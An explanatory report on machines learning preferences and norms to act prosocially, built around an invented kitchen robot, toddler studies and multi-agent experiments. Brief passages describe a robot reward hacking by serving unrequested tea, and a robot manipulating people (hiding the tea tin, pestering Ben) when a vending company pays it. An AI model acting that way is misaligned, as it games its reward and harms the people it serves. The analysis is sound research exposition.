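# How machines might learn what people want and which social norms they keep, in order to act prosocially

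## Helping, preferences and norms: the basic terms

Prosocial behaviour benefits others and often requires the one who acts to give something up. Examples include donating blood, sharing food and showing a stranger the way. Psychologists, biologists and economists have studied it for decades in people and other animals, and computer scientists now ask how to make machines behave this way. In *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018) proposed a field of "pro-social computing", devoted to machines that act prosocially and encourage people to do the same.

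A machine can often avoid doing harm by doing nothing. To help, it has to choose, from the many actions available, one that benefits somebody and that the people nearby will tolerate. So it seems to need to know both what people want and which conduct they accept from one another. Researchers have tried to teach machines both, using records of human behaviour, human judgments of described acts, plain instruction and correction. How these two kinds of knowledge relate is less obvious than it seems, as is whether a machine must know what people want before it can help at all.

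### A shared kitchen

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, which they may show through their choices or state in words. In an invented example, a robot helps in the shared kitchen of a small office where Ana and Ben work. At ten in the morning, Ana prefers tea and Ben prefers coffee.

Then the clean cups run out. Ben is holding the last one when Ana comes in. He gives it to her and washes a dirty mug for himself. He gives some weight to what Ana gets as well as to what he gets himself, and this, rather than his taste in drinks, explains his choice. Economists call that weight his social preferences.

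The kitchen also has a norm that whoever empties the coffee pot refills it. Nobody wrote this down, but newcomers pick it up within a week or so, and anyone who leaves the pot empty can expect a remark. The remark is a sanction, which is a response by others to a violation. Sanctions can range from a frown to exclusion from the group.

### Helping on purpose and helping by accident

Suppose the robot runs the tap for ten seconds every morning to clear the pipes, and one morning Ana's kettle is under it. The kettle fills and Ana gets her tea sooner. Whether the robot has behaved prosocially depends on the definition, and researchers often don't give one. *Prosocial behavior and altruism* (Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann, 2022) reviewed 273 articles on these topics from four psychology journals and found a relevant definition in only 70.

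The definitions they did collect differ over what makes an act prosocial. Some authors go by consequences ("any action that benefits another", in one formulation), so they would have to count the lucky kettle. Others go by the intention to benefit someone. They would count a private prayer for a friend's health, although it probably does nothing for the friend, but not the kettle. Still others define prosocial behaviour as whatever a society values. Pfattheicher and colleagues point out that this could include militant acts that harm an outside group. It also fails to separate helping from following norms, a distinction needed here because the robot could refill the pot last thing on a Friday, to general approval, and benefit nobody.

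Researchers who compare children with other primates disagree about which acts count as prosocial. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, set three conditions: the act benefits another individual, the actor intends that result, and nobody forces the actor. This excludes accidents. It also excludes failed attempts, because an observer would have to guess at a goal that the actor never reached. Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025), in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes*, would include failed attempts. They argue that anyone who excludes accidents is already judging intentions, and can judge them just as well when the attempt fails. This seems right, and the distinction is useful for machines. A robot that brings Ana coffee she doesn't want, because its records list her as a coffee drinker, has a different fault from a robot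 that ignores her, and needs a different repair.

We can test whether a robot acts for someone's benefit without deciding whether it has a mind, though it is fair to ask what "intention" could mean for a robot. The checks that Kopp and colleagues recommend for animals don't require knowing what is in the animal's mind. One is to compare what the animal does when a possible beneficiary is present with what it does when none is. The robot with the tap fails this check because it runs the water whether or not Ana is in the building. A robot that boils water when Ana wants tea, and stops when she changes her mind, is acting for her benefit in the only sense needed here.

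It is harder to settle who decides what counts as a benefit. Li and colleagues consider the recipient, the actor and the researcher as judges, and find problems with each. If the recipient decides, a parent who buckles a protesting child into a car seat has not acted prosocially, which sounds wrong. Similarly, the robot in the kitchen might hand Ben a decaf at five in the afternoon to protect his sleep, although he asked for regular coffee. If a benefit is whatever the recipient wants, then a machine that helps on purpose must, almost by definition, have some idea of what people want. The claim that helping requires knowledge of preferences is therefore only worth testing with a looser notion of benefit, under which Ben might gain from a cup he did not want.

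A smaller question is whether a prosocial act must have a cost to the helper. Paiva and colleagues include cost in their definition, while Kopp and colleagues leave it out, remarking that most acts cost at least the chance to do something else. For the robot, the cost would be battery charge and time away from other chores. The review *Prosocial Involvement as a Positive Youth Development Construct* reports a stricter convention: writers usually exclude paid service work and acts that fulfil a professional obligation. This would disqualify the robot altogether, since it does nothing but its job. But the exclusion screens out people who help because someone pays them, and there seems little reason to apply it to a machine that earns no wage.

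Altruism is narrower than prosocial behaviour. Many psychologists use the word only for help whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. So an employee who flatters the boss to win a promotion is acting prosocially, at least in intention, but not altruistically. The discussion below does not depend on whether a robot could be altruistic.

### Two meanings of "social preferences"

The phrase "social preferences" can be confusing because it has two meanings. It can mean the preferences of other people in one's surroundings, such as Ana's preference for tea. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, treat knowing these preferences as part of understanding other agents. They warn that this knowledge is hard to get, since people may lack full access to their own preferences and sometimes have reason to misstate them. The phrase can also have its meaning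 from economics, which is how much a person cares about what others get.

A simple formula shows the second meaning. Let *b* stand for what Ben gets from an outcome and *a* for what Ana gets, and suppose Ben picks the outcome with the highest value of

*b* + *w* × *a*.

The number *w* is the weight Ben gives to Ana. At zero he ignores her, at one he counts her gains like his own, and below zero he would pay to see her lose. Say the clean cup is worth 2 to Ben and 4 to Ana, who has a meeting in five minutes. If he keeps it the total is 2, and if he hands it over the total is 4*w*, so he hands it over only when *w* is above one half. (One cup does not pin the number down, of course, and Ben may simply have been brought up to let others go first.)

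This report uses "preferences" for what people want, which some argue a machine must learn before it can help them. From here on, "social preferences" means only how much people care about each other, which other research infers from their behaviour. A robot could know every drink order in the office without knowing whether Ben would mind waiting for his.

### What makes something a norm

A social norm is a group's shared standard for what conduct is acceptable in a situation, which members expect one another to follow. A descriptive norm is what people in the group usually do, and an injunctive norm is what they think ought to be done. In the kitchen, most people leave their spoons in the sink (descriptive), although nearly everyone thinks spoons belong in the dishwasher (injunctive). Refilling the pot is both usual and expected.

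Not everyone would call the spoons in the sink a norm. Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, use the word for shared definitions of desirable conduct and exclude statistical averages of what people do. Setman and Kelly (2020) count both the rule against theft and rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation as norms, and they note that a norm can guide behaviour effectively without being codified.

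A habit is not a norm of this kind just because everyone shares it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would do regardless of what they expected of others. The same entry describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe both that others follow it and that others think one ought to. These beliefs correspond closely to descriptive and injunctive norms. Ben refills the pot, even when he would much rather not, because he believes his colleagues do it and expect him to. If he found out that everyone else had stopped months ago, he might well stop too.

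Two cases from that entry show why a machine could not infer norms directly from what it sees or what people tell it. Among the Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972, hunters went out alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. There was hardly any sharing to observe, yet the norm of sharing explained why they hunted alone. Similarly, people leave a last mouthful in a shared pot so that they won't be the one who emptied it and has to refill it. A robot that counted refills would miss that norm. In the second case, a survey of landlords, all of those interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. What people personally accept can differ widely from what they believe the group accepts, and their belief about the group often has more influence on what they do.

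### Agents, rewards and language models

*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) defines an agent as an artificial entity that makes decisions in a physical or simulated environment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent more narrowly, as one that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain results, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A *learning* agent is one whose choices change with experience. The kitchen robot, for example, is a learning agent if experience makes it better at handling the morning's work.

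Many learning agents use a reward function, a set of numbers that a designer assigns to situations or actions and that the agent tries to maximise. The designer might set +1 for each cup delivered and −5 for each spill. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions, receives the numbers, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The numbers are only a score and need not involve pleasure. If they fit the designer's purpose badly, the agent can score well without doing what the designer wanted. At +1 per cup, the robot could score highly by bringing Ana many cups of tea she never asked for. Tennant and colleagues list this problem, called reward hacking, among the main risks of learned behaviour.

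Confusingly, Dafoe and colleagues list "reward function" as another name for a person's preferences, alongside "values", "goals" and "utility function". One reason for this usage is that some methods model people as if they too were maximising a set of numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers the numbers that would best explain a person's observed behaviour. But Ana's liking for tea is different from the +1 in the robot's software, and the two may not match.

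A language model is a program that has learned patterns from an enormous quantity of text and uses them to produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of connected nodes, and a procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not. The finished model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add memory, tools and software that lets it plan and act. If such a model controlled the robot's arm, someone could say "Ana has gone off tea" and the robot could change its plans for the morning.

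### Writing the rules or learning them

Programmers could also write the kitchen's rules themselves, such as "when the pot is empty, refill it" and "never take a cup that someone is using". Tennant and colleagues call this the top-down approach. Anyone can read the rules and check whether the machine kept them, but no list covers every case. If Ben has emptied the pot to descale it, the robot should leave it alone, but the programmer did not think of descaling. Rules also miss wishes that people never put into words, and they can conflict with each other. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot gets stuck because each step threatens to break one of two laws, and its human companions are left in danger while its task goes unfinished. Tennant and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which real robots with built-in ethical rules fell into similar deadlocks.

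The bottom-up approach is to let the machine learn from human data, such as recordings of people in the kitchen or people's ratings of what the robot did. A machine that learns this way can pick up things nobody could have spelled out, and it may cope with some situations it has never met. But it needs many examples, someone can corrupt it by feeding it bad ones, and it contains no written rules for an inspector to read. Tennant and colleagues found in 2023 that most methods relied mainly on either learning or written rules. They argued for combining the two, for example by training a language model against a written list of principles.

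This raises two main questions about the kitchen robot. Must it learn what others want, for instance that Ana wants tea, before it can help them? And how could people teach it norms that they keep and enforce but have never written down, like the one about the pot?

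## The argument that a machine must first learn what others want

The case for learning preferences first has four steps.

1. A prosocial act aims at another's benefit.
2. What benefits a person depends at least partly on what that person wants.
3. Wants differ from person to person, and nobody can see them directly.
4. So a machine that has not learned what people want can help them only by luck, or because its designers guessed well.

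The argument seems obviously right for a robot serving drinks in a kitchen. Ana prefers tea and Ben prefers coffee, but their faces don't show it, so a robot that has learned neither preference can only guess.

However, the argument's first step is about what the helper intends, while its last is about whether the help succeeds. If intentions make an act prosocial, as Li and colleagues hold, then a robot that brings Ana coffee because it mistakenly believes she would like it has already behaved prosocially. It needed some belief about what she wants, but not a correct one. So the conclusion works better as a claim about what a machine needs in order to help reliably. That claim is still worth testing, since a well-meaning helper that keeps bringing the wrong drink is of little use.

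The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the idea its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues argue instead that cooperation can depend on knowing what others want. In their example, two researchers are each choosing a problem to work on. One will only be happy with a particular problem, while the other would take either as long as they work together. If the easygoing one doesn't know what the other prefers, they can end up working apart, and both lose. But they say only that such knowledge is sometimes critical, mainly because it helps an agent predict what its partner will do. An agent that could already predict its partner well enough could cooperate without it.

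Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, want machines to take account of human values, intentions and beliefs. In their example, a robot starts vacuuming while a man is trying to nap, and he tells it never to do that again. A robot that took him literally would never vacuum again, but one that understood he wanted to sleep would stop and finish once he was awake or out of the house. They call the ability to think about other minds a prerequisite for learning from people and teaching them, which is narrower than helping in general.

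None of these authors goes as far as step 4. Russell's machine, for instance, is designed to start out uncertain about what people want.

### When people want what is bad for them

Step 2 includes the words "at least partly" because people sometimes want things that harm them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could accurately predict when this person will smoke next and still be wrong about what they value.

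One explanation for such behaviour is that people give too much weight to rewards that arrive soon. Suppose someone divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. To them, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so they take the $100. If both offers are pushed back thirty days, they prefer to wait the extra day for the $110, because 100 ÷ 31 is about 3.2 and 110 ÷ 32 is about 3.4. But when the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

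Evans and colleagues built this tendency into a program that infers what people want from what they do. They showed it three trips by an invented character who ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the cafe, while a version without the tendency inferred that the character preferred donuts. People seem to reason more like the first program. Volunteers saw a character who had chosen the cafe before turn off towards the donuts, and the explanation they rated highest was that the character had given in to temptation.

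Suppose Ben eats a biscuit every afternoon and tells Ana every evening that he wishes he hadn't. The robot will keep the tin full if it infers his wants from what he eats, but hide it if it goes by what he says. A defender of step 2 could say that a person's real wants are the ones they would stand by on reflection, or could concede that some benefits, like a good night's sleep, don't depend on wants at all.

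I think step 2 holds either way. Even a robot designed to protect Ben's health would need to know whether he has a deadline tonight and would gladly give up some sleep for a proper coffee. But the robot now has to learn more than what people chose.

### What toddlers know when they start to help

Toddlers begin helping early in their second year, while they are still learning to understand what other people want. This makes them a good test of the claim that wants are hidden and that a helper must learn them before helping.

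*Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997) reports the best-known experiment. An experimenter gave 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months two bowls to taste from, one of Goldfish crackers and one of raw broccoli, and 93% of the children preferred the crackers. She then tasted both foods, acting delighted with one and disgusted by the other for about ten seconds each. For about half the children she acted as if she liked the crackers, as most of them did, and for the rest she acted as if she liked the broccoli. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

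When the experimenter had liked the broccoli, 87% of the 14-month-olds who gave her anything gave her crackers instead, compared with 31% of the 18-month-olds. When she had liked the crackers, 72% of the younger children and 76% of the older ones chose correctly. Repacholi and Gopnik concluded that by 18 months children understand that someone else can want something they don't want themselves.

The result for the 14-month-olds comes from a small number of children. Most of them (68%) gave the experimenter nothing, and in the broccoli group the figure was 81%. That left about eight children in that group, seven of whom offered crackers. The result for the 18-month-olds also depends on a few weeks of age. When Repacholi and Gopnik split them into a younger and an older half, the younger half did no better than chance in the broccoli condition, while the older half was wrong only 8% of the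 time.

Later research suggests that the change happens at an older age, or at least gradually. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, point to two subsequent studies in which even the older toddlers' ability to set aside their own preference was fragile. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, asked parents whether their child understood that other people might like broccoli even if the child didn't. They estimate that half of children understand this by 28 or 29 months, though parents may notice it later than an experimenter testing for it would. Parents' reports also suggest that half of children know what they themselves want by 8 or 9 months.

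But by any of these estimates, toddlers start helping before they grasp that other people's wants can differ from their own. Hobbs and Spelke describe experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which 14-month-olds readily handed an adult an object he was straining to reach. The toddlers did much worse when they had to work out his goal from his earlier actions. For example, after watching him stack books, they did not reliably put back one that fell off.

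Hobbs and Spelke examined this difference in five experiments. In the first, 14-month-olds watched a person reach repeatedly for the same one of two toys, a ball and a teddy bear. Their looking times during her later reaches showed that they had registered which toy she wanted. In the others, both objects were out of her reach and she asked the child for help. Both 14- and 24-month-olds understood that she wanted something and handed her an object. When she could no longer see the objects, only the 24-month-olds used her earlier choice to pick the right one. The 14-month-olds picked correctly only when she could see the object and was looking and reaching towards it as she asked.

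So a 14-month-old can help on purpose while knowing almost nothing about anyone's lasting preferences, because seeing someone reach for an object is enough. Similarly, if Ana is on tiptoe with her fingers an inch from the tea tin, the robot can pass it to her without knowing her taste in drinks. The robot has arguably still learned what she wants, just a second before helping, but then "must first learn" means only "must notice". When nobody is reaching, the younger toddlers guess, as we would expect if the argument were right. The experiments support a narrower claim than step 4, namely that a helper needs to have learned someone's preferences when their present behaviour doesn't reveal them and the obvious guess is wrong.

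A helper can also do well without thinking about anyone's mind. In a task designed by David Buttelmann and colleagues, an adult tries to get into a box, and the right way to help him depends on whether he wrongly believes that a toy is inside. Very young children often help correctly, which some psychologists take as evidence that they understand his mistake. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2017) dispute this in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, proposing instead that children use the facts of the situation to work out what there is good reason to do. A robot might do the same. If the coffee pot is empty and six people have a meeting in ten minutes, it could conclude that coffee is likely to be welcome without considering what any of them is thinking.

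In other cases, knowing what someone wants is not enough to help them. Gweon and colleagues describe an experiment with a toy that has 20 buttons, of which only 3 play music. When children showed the toy to someone who knew nothing about it, they pressed all 20 so that the person wouldn't assume every button worked. If the person already knew that only a few did, the children pressed just the 3. Both learners wanted to find out how the toy works, but they needed different help because they knew different things. If Ana wants tea and the robot has moved the tin, it may help her most by telling her where the tin is.

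### Help that suits nearly everyone

Some guesses about what people want are very good, so the designers' guess is not always the poor substitute for learning that step 4 assumes. In the 1997 study, for example, giving every child a cracker without learning anything about them would have pleased about nine in ten.

Many adult needs are more uniform than that. Nobody in the office wants to be scalded, slip on a wet floor or drink from a mouldy mug. A robot can help everyone there by following a rule, written by its designers, to mop up every spill. The designers had to know what people want, but the robot did not have to learn it.

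Learning what each person wants helps more when people want different things. Suppose the right drink is worth 10 to whoever gets it and the wrong one −5. In an office where 95% of people want tea and the rest want coffee, a robot that serves everyone tea provides an average value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25 per drink. If it knew everyone's order, the average would be 10, so learning would add only 0.75. In an office split evenly between tea and coffee, serving everyone tea provides an average of 2.5, so learning would add 7.5.

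A machine can help someone without knowing what they want, by making sure they can get whatever it is. Du and colleagues, in *AvE* (2020), proposed that a machine could assist a person without inferring a goal, by increasing the person's power to affect what happens next. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained agents to behave altruistically on a similar principle, by giving another agent more choices.

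Suppose boxes from a delivery cover the kitchen counter, so Ana can reach the kettle but not the coffee machine or the fridge. If the robot doesn't know why she came in and treats the three as equally likely, the chance that she can get what she came for is one in three. Once the robot moves the boxes, she can reach all three, so it has helped her without working out which one she wanted.

But a robot that only counted options could fill the counter with a dozen flavoured syrups that nobody uses before it unblocked the kettle. To unblock the kettle first, it would need some idea of which options people care about. That is still knowledge of preferences, though less specific than knowing Ana's order.

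An extra option can also make someone worse off. Evans and colleagues describe Beth, who takes a longer route to the vegetarian cafe because she knows she would give in if she passed the donut shop. A helper trying to widen her choices might open a second donut shop on the longer route, exposing her to the temptation she was avoiding. A robot that put the biscuit tin back on the counter would do the same to Ben.

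### Taking oneself as a guide

The 14-month-olds who offered crackers to a broccoli lover may have been guessing her taste from their own. This is sensible if you know nothing else about a person, because your own taste is some evidence about theirs. When the experimenter shared the children's taste, most of those who gave her something chose the food she liked.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, gave simulated agents a rule of this kind. During training, each agent receives the other agents' observations and actions but never their rewards. From its own experience it learns to predict what reward it would get in a given situation. It then applies this prediction to another agent's situation, which gives an estimate of what it would have earned in the other's place. The researchers also built in some concern for others, much like the weight *w*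 that Ben gives to Ana. In the simplest version, an agent tries to maximise

its own reward + *α* × the others' average estimated outcome,

where *α* sets how much it cares.

The agents played three games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. With five agents, the door opens if at least three pull at the same moment, and every agent standing at the door then gains 10 points. The best total is 17, when three pull and two leave. Agents that cared only about their own reward never learned to pull the lever, because pulling it benefits only other agents. Some of the agents that judged others by their own experience reached 17, because they had learned from their own exits that an open door is worth 10 points and could recognise what it was worth to another agent.

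In the game Clean Up, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing unless an agent cleans a river, which earns nothing. One group of agents was averse to inequality and estimated others' rewards by assuming that everyone valued the same things they did. This group harvested more than a similar group that could read everyone's true rewards, and its poorest member earned more than twice as much as the other group's.

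This does not show that agents do better when they cannot see others' true rewards. The successful agents also estimated what others were likely to earn later, so they could tell that an agent cleaning the river would soon have apples. The agents with access to true rewards looked only at past earnings, and this difference may account for much of the gap. In the third game, Commons Harvest, where agents have to leave some apples uneaten so that more will grow, agents that could see true rewards got the best totals.

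In all these trials, every agent valued the same events equally, so an agent that assumed others were like itself was correct. Mohamed and colleagues also ran Clean Up with two of the five agents valuing an apple at 2 instead of 1. The poorest were still better off when agents assumed others were like themselves than when agents had access to true rewards, and the total harvest was similar. But no group, with or without that access, gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. Mohamed and colleagues leave open whether assuming others are like oneself would mislead agents that did try to share according to value.

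This test seems easy because every agent still liked apples. Ana and Ben differ more in whether they want coffee at all than in how much they like it. An agent that assumed they both wanted coffee would make the toddlers' mistake, and caring more about Ana would only make it bring her more coffee.

A robot has a further problem because it resembles people less than they resemble each other. The kitchen robot never gets thirsty, so it could misjudge Ana's needs if it judged them by its own. Mohamed and colleagues say that their method cannot handle agents whose rewards come from different events. They suggest that an agent could start by assuming others are like itself and then correct that assumption by watching what the others do.

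### Learning and helping at the same time

That suggestion conflicts with the claim that the machine must learn first. The robot could study Ana and help her from the first morning, although the argument is easiest to picture in two stages, with the robot studying her for a while before it starts to help.

Computer scientists study this with models called assistance games. An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, and both try to maximise the person's reward function. Only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with probabilities over what the person might want, acts on them, and revises them as it sees what the person does. There is no separate learning stage. The machine gathers information when this is likely to lead to better help, and otherwise gets on with the job. The person also has a reason to teach. If Ana knows the robot is watching, she might hold up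 the tea tin for a moment before she opens it. (The machine's motive to help comes from the designers, who gave it her reward function as its goal. Whether knowing what people want could supply a motive is a separate question.)

Suppose the robot is 70% sure that Ana wants tea this morning and not coffee. As before, the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one −5. The robot can also ask her first, which costs 1 because it interrupts her. If it serves tea at once, the expected value is

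0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5.

If it asks and she answers truthfully, it will bring the right drink, for a value of 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask.

When the robot's confidence is *p*, serving at once is worth 15*p* − 5. This equals 9 when *p* is 14/15, or about 93%. Below that the robot should ask, and above it the question is no longer worth the interruption. Put another way, asking pays when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the 15 points between a right drink and a wrong one, is more than the cost of the question. (A helper offering crackers to a toddler, with 93% of toddlers in favour, would be almost exactly at the point where it makes no difference.)

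The answer might also be unreliable. Ana could say "tea" to be polite, because the robot is already holding the teapot. If her answers are right only 95% of the time, asking is worth 8.25 instead of 9, and the robot should ask only if it is less than about 88% confident in its guess.

The robot can also learn what Ana wants by serving her a drink. Suppose her taste stays the same for five mornings, and the robot can tell from her reaction whether it brought the right drink. If it asks on the first morning, the five mornings are worth 9 + 4 × 10 = 49 points. If it serves tea without asking, they are worth 5.5 + 40 = 45.5, because even after a mistake it knows what to bring the next day. Asking is still better, but only by 3.5 points, all from the first morning.

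Now suppose Ana is on the phone, and interrupting her would reduce the value of asking by 5. Asking is then worth 5 and serving tea is worth 5.5, so the robot should try to help before it learns what she wants. It should put the tea down beside her and learn from whether she drinks it.

When mistakes are serious, a designer would be right to insist that the machine find out what people want before it acts. If the wrong drink could set off an allergy, with a penalty of 500 instead of 5, the robot should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure, even if asking annoys Ana a little.

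All of these calculations need numbers for people's preferences, such as how much Ana dislikes getting the wrong drink and how much she dislikes being interrupted. The robot can't ask Ana whether she minds questions unless it has already assumed that she doesn't mind them much. The designers therefore have to guess the numbers for the first morning, and the robot can then start to correct them. For example, it may learn that Ben hates being spoken to before his first coffee, probably from his reaction when it asks what he would like.

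## Why knowing what others want is not enough

Once the robot has learned that Ben hates being spoken to before his first coffee, it can leave him in peace. But a vending company that owned the robot could use the same knowledge against him by having the robot pester him every morning until he bought a coffee from its vending machine.

Even if a helper needs to learn what people want, this knowledge may not be enough to make it help. The machine in an assistance game helps more as it learns more, but only because of the goal its designers gave it. A machine with a different goal could learn the same things and use them for something else.

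### One fact about Ana, several uses

The formula that explained why Ben gave up the last cup also works for a machine. Suppose the robot picks the action with the highest value of

own reward + *w* × the other's reward.

Learning what Ana wants gives the robot a better estimate of her reward, but it doesn't change *w*.

Suppose making Ana's tea uses 1 point of the robot's battery charge and is worth 4 points to her, and the robot multiplies her points by a weight *w*. The robot makes the tea if 4*w* is more than 1, so *w* has to be above 0.25. If *w* is zero, the robot still knows that she wants tea but doesn't make it. Now suppose the vending company gives the robot 2 points for hiding the tea tin, which takes 4 points from Ana. The robot hides the tin if *w* is below 0.5.

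An indifferent robot will therefore manipulate Ana as soon as it gains by doing so, without any wish to hurt her (that would take a negative *w*). A robot with a *w* of 0.3 would make her tea on ordinary mornings but hide the tin whenever the company was paying, so its record of helpfulness would be a poor guide to what it would do next.

### Two hunters who know everything about each other

In a game called the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes after hare always gets 3. Both know all of this, so neither has anything left to learn about what the other wants. (In the office, the stag could be a broken fridge that takes two people to move.)

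Let *p* be the probability that the other hunter goes for stag. For a selfish hunter, stag is worth 4*p* and hare is worth 3, so it makes sense to choose stag only if *p* is at least 0.75. Two selfish hunters who are each 60% sure that the other will go for stag will both choose hare, although both would rather have hunted stag together.

If one hunter has a *w* of 1, she counts the other's reward like her own. If she hunts stag, their combined reward is 8 when he joins her and 3 when he doesn't, so the expected total is 3 + 5*p*. If she hunts hare, it is 3 when he hunts stag and 6 when he doesn't, so the expected total is 6 − 3*p*. Stag is now better for her when *p* is above 0.375. In general, the threshold is 0.75 ÷ (1 + *w*).

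One such hunter can be enough to change what both do. Suppose each starts out 60% sure that the other will hunt stag, and each round raises that by 5 percentage points if the other hunted stag or lowers it by 5 if the other hunted hare. At first she hunts stag and he hunts hare. After three rounds he is 75% sure and switches to stag. She has fallen to 45%, which is still above her threshold, so they both hunt stag from then on.

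In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved that in such games, raising the weight either player puts on the other's reward widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting stag. When they trained simulated agents on a simple two-player version, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. Since both agents do better when they hunt together, a designer who cared only about one agent's reward could still have reason to make that agent prosocial.

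The benefit shrank in some larger games. When five agents were all connected to each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort among five players determined everyone's payoff, the group coordinated badly even when all five were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that partners may exploit a prosocial agent in games where they gain by not cooperating.

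### Predicting a partner without caring about it

In the stag hunt, even a selfish agent will cooperate if it is confident enough that its partner will too. The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test. If both players cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does.

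In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents played this game for 100 rounds. Some learned from their partner's moves what sort of player it was but gave no weight to its payoffs. Pairs of these agents almost never cooperated, and neither did pairs of selfish agents without this learning. A third group could learn about a partner in the same way but put 60% of the weight on the partner's payoff and 40% on their own (*w* = 1.5). These agents cooperated with each other in 95% of rounds.

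They also cooperated with a partner that always defected, even though they predicted its defections almost perfectly. They earned nothing, while the partner earned 5 a round. With a *w* of 1.5, an agent values cooperating with a defector at 0 + 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 and defecting in return at 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5. Better predictions can't help, because the agent would cooperate whatever it predicted. Albarracin and colleagues suggest lowering the weight when a partner takes advantage, though they did not build this.

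Knowing what a partner wants can lead to more cooperation when the partner is able to respond. Albarracin and colleagues paired agents that put 30% of the weight on the partner with a player that copied its opponent's last move. The agents cooperated in 47% of rounds when they looked one move ahead and in 95% when they looked two moves ahead, because they could foresee that if they defected, the player would defect in the next round. So an agent that cares only a little about its partner may behave very well towards one that can respond in kind.

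### Agents that share a partner's hunger

These agents had their weights set by hand. Some researchers have looked for a more natural source of concern for others in homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as energy and temperature within safe limits. People often find it distressing to see others suffer, and relieving that distress is one reason to help.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave simulated agents an energy level and rewarded them for keeping it near a target. They modelled the first of their three environments on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, could eat food or pass it to the Partner, which could do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy was either high or low. At each step, high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it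 stayed until the agent ate. A run ended early if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps.

The researchers compared four kinds of Possessor. The first had no information about the Partner's energy, and the second could observe it. The third could not observe it, but its own state was coupled to the Partner's, so that what it tried to reduce was

its own shortfall + 0.5 × the Partner's shortfall.

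The fourth had both the coupling and the information.

The two kinds of Possessor without coupling rarely passed any food, and their runs stayed short. The two coupled kinds learned to keep both agents fed. Without information about the Partner's energy, the coupled Possessor passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. With that information, it was better at passing food when the Partner was low on energy. The information improved the help, but coupling led the Possessor to help in the first place.

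The second environment was a row of five positions with food at one end and the Partner trapped at the other, so the Possessor had to fetch the food and carry it across. In the third, both agents roamed a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Again, only the coupled agents learned to help.

Yoshida and Man then removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy in the first two environments. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for both agents. The Possessor could learn to read the Partner's expression by observing how its own expression changed with its energy. In the row of five positions, Possessors that had learned to do this but had no coupling kept the pair alive for about 350 steps on average, compared with more than 2,600 for those that also had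 coupling. Coupled Possessors that had never learned to read expressions still kept the pair alive for over 1,100 steps, which the researchers could not fully explain.

### How much the toy worlds can show

Some of this result follows from the set-up. Yoshida and Man point out that in the first environment a Possessor concerned only with its own energy never gains by passing food, so more information about the Partner gives it no reason to start. The coupling is also the earlier weight formula, with *w* set to 0.5 and hunger in place of reward. But the experiments also show that this weight was enough for agents to learn a sequence of helpful actions, such as fetching food and carrying it to the Partner, without a separate reward for each one.

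Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a much simpler agent that plans but does not learn, to trace exactly why it helped. He also let runs continue after the Partner died, because ending them could have given a selfish agent a hidden reason to keep the Partner alive. The agent again helped only when coupled. Helping stopped when he switched the coupling off or fed it a false reading of the Partner's energy, although the agent could still plan and act as before.

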